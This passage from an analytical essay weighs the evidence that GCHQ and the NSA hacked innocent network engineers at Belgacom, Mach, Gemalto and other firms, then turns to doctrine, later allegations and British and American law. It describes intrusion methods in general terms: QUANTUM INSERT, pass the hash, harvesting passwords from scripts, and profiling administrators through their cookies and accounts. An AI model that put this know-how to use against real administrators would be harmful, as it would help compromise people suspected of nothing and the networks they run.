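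The company knew none of this when employees at BICS complained of trouble receiving email in the summer of 2012. The technical team could not find the fault. The problem returned in June 2013, and was worse, after a Windows update reached the mail server. Microsoft could not explain it either. Belgacom's security team began to suspect an infection and called in Fox-IT, the Dutch company that later reproduced QUANTUM INSERT in its laboratory. Investigators told The Intercept that if the mail server had not failed, the malware would probably have stayed there for several more years.

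The malware, which researchers call Regin, posed as Microsoft software and contained code names that also appear in GCHQ documents. It had infected more than 120 of the company's computer systems, including up to 70 personal computers. Nobody has said how many of the personal computers belonged to engineers, and malware can spread from one machine to others, so the figure of 70 is not a count of the people GCHQ targeted.

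The investigators also found that someone had compromised the large Cisco routers at the core of the international network. This would mean that GCHQ achieved its original aim, but the claim rests on anonymous sources who could not examine the routers, because Belgacom allowed only Cisco's employees to touch them. Belgacom soon afterwards told Fox-IT to stop its investigation. It is also unclear how GCHQ broke into the routers. The Intercept's 2018 article says the agency stole the engineers' keys to the secure parts of the network, while its 2014 reconstruction leaves open whether GCHQ hacked the routers remotely or tampered with them before delivery. The first four of the five steps are well documented at Belgacom. The fifth very probably happened, but the public evidence does not show exactly how.

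On 30 August 2013 parts of the malware deleted themselves, apparently because GCHQ had realised that Belgacom had found it. Belgacom carried out its own clean-up two weeks later. On 16 September it announced that there was no indication of any impact on customers or their data, which is hard to reconcile with GCHQ's accounts of the roaming links. It later told a European Parliament committee that the clean-up had been "meticulous", but one source familiar with the investigation thought that some of the malware was still there.

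Belgacom replaced thousands of computers for several million euros and committed more than $55 million to improving its security. It set up a cyberdefence unit, hired people to attack its own network, and trained staff to recognise hacking attempts. It also reduced the number of computers that could reach the sensitive parts of its systems, which was the change most directly related to what GCHQ had exploited. Britain has never publicly acknowledged the operation, and a Belgian criminal inquiry had led to no charges by early 2018.

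### When did GCHQ get in?

Accounts differ on when the hack began. NRC Handelsblad and De Standaard broke the news of the infection on 16 September 2013. Four days later, Der Spiegel published the first documents showing that GCHQ was responsible. The Washington Times (2013) quoted Der Spiegel as citing a document that indicated access had been possible "since 2010". The Intercept also dated the attack on the engineers to 2010 in its November 2014 article on the malware. A month later it described a hack in stages "between 2010 and 2011", and in 2018 it dated the hack to January to December 2011.

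GCHQ's preparatory work may have given it a foothold on the outward-facing machines in 2010, and the attack on the engineers may have followed early in 2011. This is a guess, because the slides don't date either event. The firmest evidence is the review covering January to March 2011, which shows that GCHQ had its access by the end of March.

Accounts of the discovery differ less. The Intercept mentions the spring of 2013 once, but its detailed account begins in June. Fabrice Clément, Belgacom's head of security, gave the date as 21 June. On that day someone in Belgium uploaded a sample of the malware to VirusTotal, a public website that checks suspicious files. According to The Intercept's sources, the uploader was one of Belgacom's system administrators, who was trying to identify the malware. If these dates are right, the implants had gone unnoticed for at least two years.

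### Mach and Comfone

When somebody makes a call abroad, the foreign operator recovers the cost from the caller's home operator. Clearing houses handle these payments, and the records they process show who connected to which network and when. Operation WYLEKEY, the MyNOC project against clearing houses, could have given access to both these records and the encrypted links between the clearing houses and the mobile operators.

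Der Spiegel saw GCHQ's list of the companies concerned. Comfone, a Swiss company in Bern, and Mach were at the top. Mach had since split in two, with one part under Syniverse and the other called Starhome Mach. Syniverse was also on the list.

Der Spiegel gives two numbers for the Mach staff. GCHQ had "identified three network engineers" to target, and it had also prepared "six targeting packs for key individuals", which the magazine describes as attack tools tailored to the computers of six employees. Later reports often gave only one of the numbers. IBTimes UK's *GCHQ Targeted Telecoms Staff Through Fake LinkedIn Website*, for example, gave the six. The two figures need not conflict, because the three engineers could be among the six, or GCHQ could have found more people later.

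One of the people GCHQ investigated was a computer expert at Mach's Indian branch. A GCHQ diagram put his name in red crosshairs and showed his work computers, private computers (including a "suspected tablet PC"), Skype name, Gmail account, social network profile, and the internet addresses he used for work and at home. Der Spiegel called him innocent and reported nothing to suggest that GCHQ suspected him of anything.

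Der Spiegel also wrote that GCHQ had access to the cookies on his computers. The agency intercepted cookies in bulk, so it could have found the same information by searching MUTANT BROTH, without hacking him. The diagram shows that GCHQ watched him closely, but it does not prove on its own that the agency had broken into his computer.

There is better evidence that GCHQ obtained information from Mach. Der Spiegel reported that the agency used QUANTUM INSERT there. According to an internal summary, WYLEKEY produced detailed information on the company's communications infrastructure and key individuals. According to another document, the agency had "knowledge of and access to encrypted links" between the clearing houses and various mobile operators. Syniverse answered that there had been "no known breaches" of its own or Mach's data centres by any government agency. This denial is narrow because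 the method starts with an employee's computer, not a data centre. Starhome Mach said it was beginning a full security audit.

The evidence about Comfone is weaker. Der Spiegel's article shows only that the company was high on the list, and Comfone said it knew of no infiltration. Trade reports soon went further. *GCHQ used fake LinkedIn and Slashdot to hack GRX providers and OPEC* (Paganini, 2013) listed Comfone among the companies that British agents had attacked. In 2018 The Intercept, which had its own copy of the Snowden documents, wrote that GCHQ had broken into Comfone's systems. It gave no date or method and mentioned no staff.

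### Stellar, Cetel and IABG

GCHQ took a similar interest in Stellar, Cetel and IABG, three German satellite internet companies. Their ground stations, known as teleports, connected remote places such as oil platforms, mines and refugee camps to the internet. Cetel's customers were mainly in Africa and the Middle East, and a northern European country used it to connect its embassies. IABG also did a good deal of work for the German armed forces.

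An undated 26-page GCHQ paper gives the operation's purpose as "in-depth knowledge of key satellite IP service providers in Germany". Poitras, Rosenbach and Stark (2014), in *‘A’ for Angela Merkel*, reported in Der Spiegel that the operation ran from the listening station at Bude in Cornwall and concentrated on the points where the ground stations fed their customers' traffic into the wider internet. GCHQ also wanted to identify the companies' suppliers and important customers.

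The paper instructs analysts to find employees, particularly engineers, and have them "tasked", the agencies' word for placing someone under surveillance. It lists the names and email addresses of 16 people at Stellar, including its chief executive, Christian Steffen, who told Der Spiegel that he was shocked. For IABG, it lists the company's routers and gives 16 staff email addresses as possible targets. At Cetel, the analysts found four "servers of interest" and compiled a full list of customers.

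It is less certain which of these companies GCHQ hacked. The Intercept (2014), which had seen the same files, reported that the agency had hacked the servers of Stellar and Cetel and had "targeted" IABG. Laura Poitras of The Intercept and her colleagues wrote in Der Spiegel that GCHQ appeared to have infiltrated Cetel and hacked IABG's ground station, but they described no break-in at Stellar. The two articles agree only on Cetel, so the paper must be open to more than one reading. Router addresses and server names do not prove a hack, because an agency can collect both by tapping cables or scanning from outside.

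Neither article describes an attack on a named employee's computer. At most, the articles show that GCHQ had the staff's addresses and intended to monitor them.

### Gemalto and the people who sent the keys

The NSA and GCHQ targeted Gemalto, a SIM card maker, to get the secret keys in its cards. In April 2010 the two agencies set up a joint Mobile Handset Exploitation Team, and one of its main tasks was to get into the networks of companies that made SIM cards. The keys were vulnerable during delivery because a SIM maker has to send each mobile operator a file with the keys for its new cards, and many makers sent these files by email or ordinary file transfer with weak encryption or none.

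The useful targets were therefore people who exchanged key files, whether or not they administered any systems. According to The Intercept (2015), GCHQ found them by searching their email and Facebook accounts with XKEYSCORE, the NSA's system for querying intercepted communications. In a trial, a program scored more than 150 email addresses by how often their users mentioned certain technical terms related to keys. Analysts then searched the highest-scoring accounts more intensively. Someone at the Chinese equipment maker Huawei had the highest score, and the trial also included Belgacom employees.

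The number of keys GCHQ obtained depended heavily on whose email it searched. In one two-week period it went through the email of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys, or about 60 per person. In another it searched just six addresses and obtained 85,000, or about 14,000 per address. The two periods may not be comparable in other respects, but the email of one careless person who handled large batches of cards evidently yielded more keys than that of a hundred others.

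Encryption could also attract attention. GCHQ noticed that a Gemalto employee in Thailand was sending files encrypted with PGP, a widely used program. The analysts, who did not claim to have read the files, took the encryption as a sign that the contents might be valuable. They wrote that he would be "a good place to start" if they wanted to expand the operation against Gemalto.

In 2011 GCHQ launched an operation called HIGHLAND FLING to search the email of Gemalto employees in France and Poland. It hoped to get into the company's French headquarters and central data stores, and into the Polish factories that put encryption keys on SIM cards. It also obtained some employees' Facebook usernames and passwords.

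The claim that GCHQ broke into Gemalto's own network comes from a GCHQ slide, *CNE access to core mobile networks*. The slide says that the agency had "successfully implanted several machines", and adds, "believe we have their entire network". It also mentions hacking the machines of sales staff at mobile operators for customer information, and those of network engineers for network maps. The NSA specialist wanted both customer information and network maps from an administrator.

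Gemalto (2015) published its own findings six days after the story broke and accepted that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It had records of two sophisticated attacks that might have been part of the operation. In June 2010 somebody tried to spy on the office network at one of its French sites, and in July somebody sent one of its customers emails that appeared to come from Gemalto and carried a malicious attachment. Around the same time, attackers tried several times to get into the computers of employees who dealt regularly with customers. One would expect an attacker to choose these employees if the aim was to intercept keys on their way to customers.

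But the company denied a massive theft, saying that the attacks had reached only its office networks and that it kept the keys on isolated ones. It also said it had never supplied four of the twelve operators in GCHQ's documents, including the Somali one that accounted for 300,000 keys. By its reading, only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges that GCHQ had recorded came from SIM suppliers. Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* reported that several security researchers had told The Intercept these assurances were far too optimistic.

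The researchers have a point about the network. Gemalto relied on records of attacks it had noticed, and after less than a week it could hardly rule out the kind of intrusion that Belgacom had missed for two years. "Believe we have their entire network" does not prove a complete breach either, since its author was expressing a hope about data that colleagues were still working through. Gemalto's account of the key deliveries is more convincing, because GCHQ's documents partly support it. The agency's automated harvesting failed against Pakistani operators, which were priority targets, and its analysts suspected that those operators used more secure key transfers. Gemalto confirmed that it was sending them keys through its secure system at the time.

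It is therefore well established that GCHQ read employees' messages and took large numbers of keys from them. Based on its own account, it probably also planted malware on several computers at Gemalto. The public evidence does not show that it stole keys in bulk from inside the company.

### OPEC

In its article about LinkedIn, Der Spiegel wrote that GCHQ had also used QUANTUM INSERT to infiltrate the computer network at the Vienna headquarters of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. The Intercept included OPEC in its 2018 list of organisations that GCHQ had hacked. Neither article identifies the people whose computers GCHQ attacked or says whether any of them ran the network.

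*GCHQ hacked GRX and OPEC employees via Quantum inserts, Snowden papers show* (l33tdawg, 2013) mentions "nine members of OPEC" among the targets. Given the title, this probably means nine employees rather than nine member countries, but the short post is a second-hand summary. Unlike the other cases, OPEC was a likely intelligence target in its own right, so GCHQ may have gone after its staff for what they knew rather than for access to anyone else's communications.

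### Who was listed, watched or hacked?

News reports often describe all these employees as "targeted", which can mean anything from an entry in a spreadsheet to an implant on a laptop. In the table, "listed" means GCHQ recorded people as being of interest, "watched" means it collected their communications or browsing, and "hacked" means it took control of a computer they used.

| Organisation | Staff listed | Staff watched | Staff hacked |
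|---|---|---|---|
| Belgacom | Three named engineers; others in maintenance and security | Yes, including the three engineers' browsing | Yes: six machines in the engineers' range, and later up to 70 personal computers with unknown users |
| Mach | Three network engineers; six "key individuals" | Yes, at least one employee in India | Probably: Der Spiegel reports QUANTUM INSERT attacks but no number of victims |
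| Comfone | No staff known, only the company | Not known | Not known; The Intercept reports a break-in at the company |
| Stellar | 16 employees, including the chief executive | Planned, and Der Spiegel reports that GCHQ did it | No evidence; reports differ on its servers |
| Cetel | Engineers and executives, number not known | As at Stellar | No evidence; both reports describe a break-in to its servers |
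| IABG | 16 email addresses | As at Stellar | No evidence; reports differ on its ground station |
| Gemalto | Individuals in several countries, number not known | Yes, through email and Facebook | Probably: GCHQ claimed "several machines" with unknown users |
| Other companies in the 2010 key trials | Most of the 150 or more scored addresses | Yes, including most of the 130 people in one two-week search | No evidence from the trials, which relied on intercepted email |
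| OPEC | Nine people, on a second-hand report | Not known | Probably: Der Spiegel reports that QUANTUM INSERT got GCHQ into the network |

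## Was this official doctrine, and did it continue?

GCHQ hacked engineers at Belgacom and very probably at Mach, but two operations don't prove that hacking administrators was a standard method. A few keen analysts may have done it when it suited them. The difference affects the risk today, because an organisation's standard methods usually outlast the people who invented them.

"Doctrine" here means a method that an organisation teaches, funds and repeats. A lawyer might also require a signed order, and the evidence doesn't meet that stricter test, because no leaked order or manual contains an instruction to hack administrators. But an agency can rely on a method for years without writing it down as policy, and the engineers it targets are no safer if it does.

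### Did the agencies teach it?

The NSA posts of 2012 are weak evidence of official doctrine. The specialist introduced them as a short series on things "I'm trying to do with data", and said he had lately been interested in using passive collection to support hacking. He also asked colleagues to tell him if any of it was useful, which he would not have needed to do if he were passing on agency policy.

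He did expect some readers to know the argument already, because he described the post on why it is good to target administrators as background and told anyone who knew this to skip ahead. In the next post he wrote that hacking an administrator is "usually a golden ticket into the network", and the word "usually" suggests that he had seen it work. The master list was still only a hope, but the practice it would have sped up apparently already existed.

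His colleagues were interested enough to leave 21 comments on the SSH post, compared with two on the introduction. The published copy gives only the number of comments, so some may have been objections. He also marked the series for release to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Much of the training at the NSA may have been informal, which would make the lack of a manual less significant. In a post from February 2012, the specialist complained that hacker conferences taught him little and advised colleagues to walk around the building instead, find people doing interesting work and ask them how they did it. He told Maass that he came to the NSA as a military linguist, got bored with the language work, and taught himself about networks from books and by asking agency veterans for tips.

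But the agencies did write down some of their methods, and an example from the same period shows what an official method looked like. The Network Tradecraft Advancement Team's slide deck *Synergising Network Analysis Tradecraft* describes a Five Eyes group whose job was to make analysts' methods "repeatable, sustainable & shareable". Its five-stage process ended with documenting, testing and refining each method. The group held two-week workshops in Australia in November 2011 and in Canada in February 2012, and recorded the results on an internal site called CRAFTY SHACK, whose slogan was "It's not tradecraft until it's documented!" One page gives ten steps for finding the servers that communicate with a mobile network, explains when to use the method and what can go wrong, and has a space for rating the difficulty.

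The group tested its work on a hypothetical new Arab Spring, found the servers it was looking for and declared the test a success. By then, three of the agencies were running the same program to identify mobile gateways, which connect phone networks to the internet.

The slides deal with gateways, app servers and a leaky Chinese phone browser, not administrators, and no published CRAFTY SHACK page covers finding the people who run a network. This is weak evidence against the idea that hunting administrators was official teaching, because journalists have published only part of the Snowden archive. The nearest thing to a written instruction is GCHQ's paper on the German satellite companies, which told analysts to find engineers and put them under surveillance. It covered a single operation and did not tell anyone to hack the engineers.

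### Did they pay for it?

The NSA was working to map other people's networks years before the posts. In *The NAC's Data/Network Operations Center (DNOC)*, Schepens (2004) wrote in an internal NSA newsletter that the agency had too few analysts to monitor all the networks it was targeting. He headed a new division that was building an automated system to map these networks and watch for changes, with help from more than 60 people in over 30 parts of the Signals Intelligence Directorate. Schepens did not mention administrators or their computers, and an agency can map a network entirely from intercepted traffic, without targeting them.

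GCHQ's work on finding operations centres is much more relevant here. According to GCHQ's slides, the challenge to automate the search came from "SDC 2009", which was probably a conference on SIGINT development, the agencies' term for finding new targets and new ways to collect from them. The slides don't show who set the challenge or whether it came with funding. The project did cost money, since the head of GCHQ's Network Analysis Centre put his name to it and Canadian software developers worked on it. The Canadian and Australian agencies had already adopted a GCHQ database design called TIDAL SURGE, so a program that one agency wrote could run on another's data without much rebuilding.

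The slides later show a live display of QUANTUM INSERT attacks, so this was a project to hack the staff of operations centres, and two agencies assigned people to it. GCHQ's MyNOC teams had their own room and hackers, which is further evidence of funding.

### Did they repeat it?

Der Spiegel reported that GCHQ used QUANTUM INSERT at Belgacom, Mach and OPEC. Belgacom and Mach were both MyNOC projects. This is a fairly strong form of repetition, because the same organisation used the same tool in the same way for the same purpose. But there are only a few cases, and journalists picked them from a large archive because they made good stories. Nobody outside the agencies can tell from them how many companies GCHQ targeted this way.

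The well-documented cases are GCHQ's. The evidence that the NSA did this repeatedly is mostly the specialist's description of his own habits, so it matters who he was. The Intercept described him as involved in the agency's effort to break into foreign routers. When Maass asked where he had stood among the NSA's hackers, he said that he had reached the point where "more people would ask me questions than I asked other people questions". This is his own account, but it fits the posts, in which he is plainly teaching others.

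As an analyst, though, he nominated targets, and TAO decided what to attack. So his posts are good evidence of what the NSA's network analysts asked for, but weaker evidence of how often they got it.

### What did the head of the NSA's hackers say?

Joyce took over TAO in April 2013, four months after the posts. His January 2016 talk is valuable because he was a senior official speaking publicly under his own name. People often cite it for the claim that the NSA gets into networks by stealing credentials.

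That wording is Schneier's, not Joyce's. *Credential Stealing as an Attack Vector* (Schneier, 2016) argued that both criminals and governments most often get into networks with stolen logins, partly because this needs no software flaw and is less likely to be discovered. To support this, Schneier summarised Joyce as having said that undisclosed flaws were overrated and that "credential stealing is how he gets into networks". Others then repeated the summary, including in a DerbyCon session on special workstations for administrators, *Deploying PAWs as Part of a Strategy to Limit Credential Theft* (2016).

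Fuller accounts of the talk place credential theft later in an attack. Ferran (2016), in *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit*, quoted Joyce at length for ABC News. Joyce's hackers got in much as other hackers do, through malicious links that people were tricked into clicking, infected websites or compromised thumb drives. But "rarely do you land where you need to be", he said, so they next had to move through the network.

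TechBeacon reported that one of TAO's main tactics after breaking in was to gain higher privileges, especially those of a domain administrator, who controls the accounts and machines on a Windows network. Joyce's team loved finding administrators' passwords written into scripts. It also used "pass the hash", in which an attacker copies the scrambled form of a password from one machine and uses it to log in to another without learning the password. And it looked for old protocols that send passwords unencrypted, the same weakness that made telnet useful to the specialist.

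Markman's *Fast-Forward*, which summarizes the 34-minute recording for university IT staff, gives the same impression. It puts the discussion of passwords in scripts and "pass the hash" at around the 20-minute mark, after Joyce's overview of how an intrusion unfolds.

The order matters because an intruder can get an administrator's credentials without identifying the administrator. If an administrator logs in to a receptionist's computer to fix a printer, the administrator's scrambled password may stay in the computer's memory, where anyone who has hacked the computer can copy it. In his talk, Joyce confirmed that TAO valued these credentials and routinely went after them, but not that it picked out individual administrators and attacked them through their personal accounts.

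Another part of the talk comes closer to that. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* reported that, during reconnaissance, Joyce's teams identified the key personnel and the email accounts that mattered. They also looked for weak points such as staff who worked from home or brought in unauthorised devices. These are recognisably the first two of the five steps. However, "key personnel" is a broad term, and at a weapons ministry it would include many people who don't administer networks.

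Joyce was also choosing his words. He was advising defenders, and eWeek reported that he recommended two-factor login and monitoring for unusual use of credentials. Charlie Miller, a security engineer who worked for the NSA from 2000 to 2005, mocked people who were "gaga over the wisdom" of its chief hacker. Schneier guessed that the NSA believed its techniques were too good for such advice to slow it down much, while the advice would hinder Russian and Chinese hackers more. If so, Joyce had good reason to leave out the methods the NSA most wanted to keep, and we can't infer from his silence about personal accounts whether TAO still attacked them.

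### Did it continue?

Snowden passed on his documents in 2013, and the specialist had left the NSA by the time he spoke to Maass, so neither source can show what the agencies did after 2013. The specialist did say that such work goes on because governments ask their agencies for intelligence and do not want to hear that something is hard to get. He said this is just as true of Russia's and China's agencies as of the NSA. When Maass asked how he would feel if someone used his own reasoning to take his credentials, he answered that everybody on the internet is a target and "every country spies". He did not disown the posts or suggest that the agency had reconsidered the idea. But these were general remarks, and he may not have known what his old colleagues were doing.

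The most detailed later allegation comes from China. On 19 October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which supplies precise time to telecommunications, finance, power and defence. The ministry said the operation began on 25 March 2022, when the NSA used a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign phone brand to take control of several employees' phones, according to the state-run newspaper China Daily (2025). The ministry did not name the brand (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025). It also said the NSA repeatedly used stolen logins to enter the centre's computers from 18 April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025).

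If this is accurate, it is the 2012 method, but it uses a flaw in a phone's messaging service instead of QUANTUM. The attacker no longer has to wait for someone to visit Facebook from the right address.

These claims warrant caution, though, because the ministry is the security service of a rival state. All these reports repeat its one post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, so their agreement is not confirmation. Security Affairs' *China finds “irrefutable evidence” of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority* quoted an English version in which the ministry called its evidence "irrefutable" and said it had stopped attempts at sabotage as well as theft. The ministry also counted 42 "special cyberattack weapons", but outsiders can do little to check that number without samples of the malware and records of where the attackers connected from.

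The resemblance to the NSA posts is weaker evidence than it looks. The posts have been public since 2014, so anyone who wanted to invent or embellish an American attack could have copied the details from them. The dates also leave almost thirteen months between the first attack on the phones and the first use of a stolen login. An agency might well wait that long, but the logins could equally have come from a source other than the phones. The reports describe the phones' owners as "staff" or "employees", which could mean network administrators or physicists who look after the clocks.

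The accusation could still be true. The NSA had the skills and, by its own former specialist's account, would not have found the method strange. A fair reading is that the NSA could easily have done something like this, but the ministry's statement does not prove that it did.

### How confident can a reader be?

Readers can be very confident that GCHQ funded this method and used it more than once between 2009 and 2013. The evidence that GCHQ taught it is thinner, but the agency set up dedicated teams and recorded the lessons, which went well beyond private experiment. "Doctrine" is a fair word for this practice, as long as it isn't taken to mean a written rule.

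The NSA's position is less certain. Its network analysts very probably tried to hack administrators routinely, and the agency did nothing visible to discourage a specialist from recommending the method to hundreds or thousands of colleagues with access to the same servers. But the posts don't show whether the agency's leaders had adopted it. Canada helped to build the tools for finding operations centres, but the slides do not show Canadian analysts using them to hack anyone. There is even less evidence about Australia and New Zealand.

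It is more likely than not that American or British hackers still target administrators when they need access to a foreign network and have no easier way in, though this is only an informed guess. The reasons for doing so remain, Joyce was still describing administrators' credentials as a prize three years after the leaks, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone ordered the agencies to stop. It is not publicly known how often they do it or whether a team like MyNOC still exists. Better evidence would probably have to come from a victim, as some did in the Belgacom case.

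## Can it be lawful or right to hack people who are suspected of nothing?

A spy agency can hack an innocent engineer abroad without breaking its own country's law, though the hack will usually be a crime where the engineer works. Each country's rules mostly protect its own people, and the administrators an agency targets are nearly always foreign. But the British rules deal directly with people who are of no intelligence interest themselves, and they raise the same question as the ethical dispute.

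### What American law protects

The clearest American rule prohibits deliberately targeting Americans without prior authorisation, so it does not protect a Kenyan or Belgian engineer. In its 2014 reply to The Intercept, the NSA called its need for a valid foreign intelligence requirement a "key part of the protections" for Americans and foreigners alike.

This limits what the NSA may collect information for, rather than whom it may hack. An administrator's password supports a valid requirement if it leads to somebody the NSA has good reason to watch, so the hack can pass this test even if the administrator is entirely innocent.

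But an American might run the routers of a phone company in Nairobi. An analyst who starts from the router's access list gets an internet address and then a webmail account. Neither reveals the engineer's nationality, and everything about the account suggests a foreigner. The word "deliberately" matters because an analyst who never finds out that the engineer is American has not deliberately targeted one. The NSA may have checked nationality later, perhaps in the unit that carried out the attacks, but it declined to say.

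Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the American surveillance law most in the news, would make little difference to any of this. It lets the government require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners it believes to be abroad. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves the scope of collection once a year, and that the law allows collection to continue until that approval expires. The current approval, given in March, runs until 17 March 2027. Companies therefore still have to comply, as McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

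Congress has not agreed on a renewal. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House voted 235 to 191 in April for a bill extending the law to 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking it up. By mid-November it was unclear whether Congress would add a renewal to the annual defence bill. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reported that officials wanted a vote before January because the new Congress arriving then would probably demand stronger warrant rules. Those rules would cover searches for Americans' information in the collected data, so they would not protect a foreign engineer.

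Section 702 could still affect an administrator who uses an American email service, because the government might be able to order the company to hand over the administrator's messages, including any network maps in them. To do that, the government would have to treat the administrator's email as a source of foreign intelligence. But the NSA does not need an American company's help to break into a laptop in Brussels. Its general authority for collecting intelligence abroad is Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that does not depend on Congress renewing Section 702.

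### How British law treats the person in the middle

Britain had no published code for this kind of hacking when GCHQ broke into Belgacom. The government published its first one on 6 February 2015 and brought it into force on 14 January 2016, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Privacy International and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Before that, outsiders could see little of how GCHQ made decisions about hacking. The Intercept reported that a senior GCHQ official had to approve any hack of a foreign organisation, and that the most sensitive ones sometimes also needed the foreign secretary's signature. GCHQ told the site that its activities were "authorised, necessary and proportionate".

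The rules are now much more detailed. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, hacking to obtain information is "equipment interference". The government's *Equipment interference code of practice* (2025) explains that an intelligence service must have a warrant if the hack would otherwise be a computer crime and has a connection with the British Islands. A hack has that connection if any of the work happens there, wherever the hacked machine is. GCHQ's hackers on the Belgacom project came from Cheltenham and Scarborough, so if they worked from England, the same operation would need a warrant today. A hack run entirely from a base abroad, which involved nobody in Britain and collected nothing about anyone there, could go ahead under an older law, section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

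For GCHQ, a minister must personally decide that the warrant is necessary, usually for national security, and proportionate. A senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, must then approve the decision, except in urgent cases, when the judge reviews it within three working days. This is a real but limited check, because the judge applies the principles of judicial review and asks whether the minister reached the decision properly, not simply what the judge would have done.

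The code's most relevant passage distinguishes two kinds of intrusion on people who are not targets. "Collateral intrusion" means obtaining information about them in passing, as when a suspect's family use the suspect's computer. If the agency proposes to hack equipment used by people of no intelligence interest, it must treat the intrusion on them as "intended intrusion". In the code's example, an agency wants to find N and proposes to hack the phone of P, an associate who is not of direct interest. P becomes the subject of the warrant, and the minister must consider whether hacking P is necessary and proportionate, and whether the agency could find N in a less intrusive way. Obtaining any information about P's family in the process counts as collateral intrusion.

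An administrator is in much the same position as P. If anything, the administrator has a stronger case for being left alone, because P at least knows N, while an engineer at a phone company has probably never heard of the customer the agency is after. On a plain reading, a British agency therefore has to justify hacking an engineer as something it intends to do, and cannot treat it as a side effect of reaching a router.

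The code of practice also weakens this protection in practice, because a warrant covers "incidental conduct", which can include interfering with non-target equipment to get information from the target equipment. An agency could describe the router as the target and the engineer's laptop as equipment it had to go through. The applicant should state any such conduct that is foreseeable, which would include hacking an engineer whom analysts have spent weeks identifying. But the application would still be about a router, and the engineer would not be the subject of the warrant.

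An agency can also obtain a warrant against a company without naming anyone who works there. The code justifies this on the grounds that the employees' identities will often be irrelevant to the intelligence and that finding them out might need further intrusion. That makes sense in the code's example, where the company itself is suspected of supplying a country under United Nations sanctions, but much less sense for a company like Belgacom, whose engineers GCHQ had already singled out by their cookies. The agency must explain why it is targeting the company and not a small number of employees, but the true reason might be that it wants the company's whole network.

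The minister must also consider the public interest in secure telecommunications and any risk to other people who use the same systems. If the equipment belongs to critical national infrastructure, the code requires a specific assessment of the risk to it. "National" most naturally means British, so this extra duty probably would not have covered Belgium's largest phone company, although the general duty would have.

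None of this rules out another operation like the one against Belgacom. GCHQ wanted to prepare for future targets, which makes it hard to judge in advance whether hacking is necessary, but Britain's intelligence services can also apply for bulk warrants. These are mainly for obtaining information about people abroad, and they suit operations too broad for anyone to assess every intrusion beforehand. They come with further controls on which material analysts may examine, but those controls would come too late for an engineer whose laptop GCHQ had already hacked to get the material. The present rules make it harder to hack engineers without recording a reason, but a minister who thought roaming data important enough could probably still approve the hacking.

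Such approval would have no legal effect in Belgium. According to a passage in the code about law enforcement agencies, a warrant makes conduct lawful only under domestic law.

### What Belgian investigators could prove

Belgacom complained to a federal prosecutor in July 2013. The inquiry that followed, code-named Trinity, brought together the federal police, the domestic secret service, military intelligence and a computer emergency team. The Intercept and the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant interviewed five people close to the inquiry, all of whom spoke anonymously.

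The investigators found that the malware had sent stolen data to servers in countries including India, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Romania. The companies that rented out the servers gave police the customers' names, which seemed to belong to people in Germany and Denmark. No such people had lived at the addresses, one of which was a theatre in Germany. Some of the payments led to Britain, but the buyers had used prepaid cards obtained anonymously in Kent and elsewhere. The best clue was that the malware contained the names "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride", which the Snowden documents use for a hacking tool of GCHQ and the NSA.

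The investigators thought this was still too circumstantial. They put the Snowden documents in their file but did not treat them as direct evidence, because the documents had come through the press and were partly redacted. Some investigators discussed asking Snowden to testify. A senior prosecutor, Frederic Van Leeuw, rejected the idea because interviewing Snowden in Russia might upset the United States, whose help Belgium needed against terrorism.

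In late 2013 Europol, the European Union's police agency, refused to help the Belgians, saying it would not investigate a member state. When The Intercept later asked which rule prevented this, a spokesman cited a policy that took effect only in May 2017. The Belgians suspected that the real reason was political and noted that Europol's director was British, though that is weak evidence.

In the autumn of 2018, Belgian newspapers described a confidential report by the federal prosecutor's office. *The Belgacom hack was the work of the UK GCHQ intelligence agency* (Paganini, 2018) relayed De Standaard's account of evidence that did not depend on Snowden. Three of the internet addresses with which the malware communicated belonged to a British company. This fits the other evidence but would not be strong evidence alone, since foreign hackers can rent British servers as easily as GCHQ rented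 Indian ones. Computable, a technology site that also relayed De Standaard, reported that the inquiry was almost complete and named no suspects whom a court could convict, because the hackers had hidden themselves too well.

According to the South China Morning Post's *British spies ‘hacked Belgian telecoms firm for minister’*, the prosecutors concluded that GCHQ had probably acted on British ministers' instructions. Intel Today's *State-Owned Telecom Giant Hacked by British Intelligence on Behalf of the US* (2018) says GCHQ acted for the United States. Both could be true, but both claims come from leaks of a document the public has not seen. The justice minister, Koen Geens, confirmed only that he had received the document.

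The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* reported that the prosecutor's office considered GCHQ the main actor and accused it of trying to sabotage the inquiry. The accusation may refer to the malware deleting itself in August 2013, a month after Belgacom's complaint. Britain also refused to cooperate. According to the South China Morning Post, the Home Office answered that cooperating "could jeopardise our sovereignty, security and public order". The same newspaper's *Belgium condemns UK over refusal to cooperate with inquiry* quoted a description of the refusal as "exceptional between EU states".

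A Brussels Times article, which Intel Today reproduced, reported that by September 2018 the prosecutor's office had advised the minister to drop the case for lack of admissible evidence against particular individuals. The Intercept's sources had expected a quiet closure with no arrests and no compensation, but none of these reports records a formal decision to close the case. The outcome was predictable because a criminal court needs a person to convict, and a secret GCHQ document required all its hacking to be "U.K. deniable". The investigators did not expect Britain to hand over individual GCHQ staff even if they could identify them. An engineer whose laptop GCHQ hacked could therefore be the victim of a crime under Belgian law but have no practical way to get justice.

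### How much harm does it do to the engineer?

The agencies' public statements are too brief to count as a moral defence of hacking administrators, but one is easy to construct. It would begin with how little each administrator suffers. The agency wants passwords and network maps and has no plan to arrest or embarrass the person, who never learns of the hack if it goes as planned.

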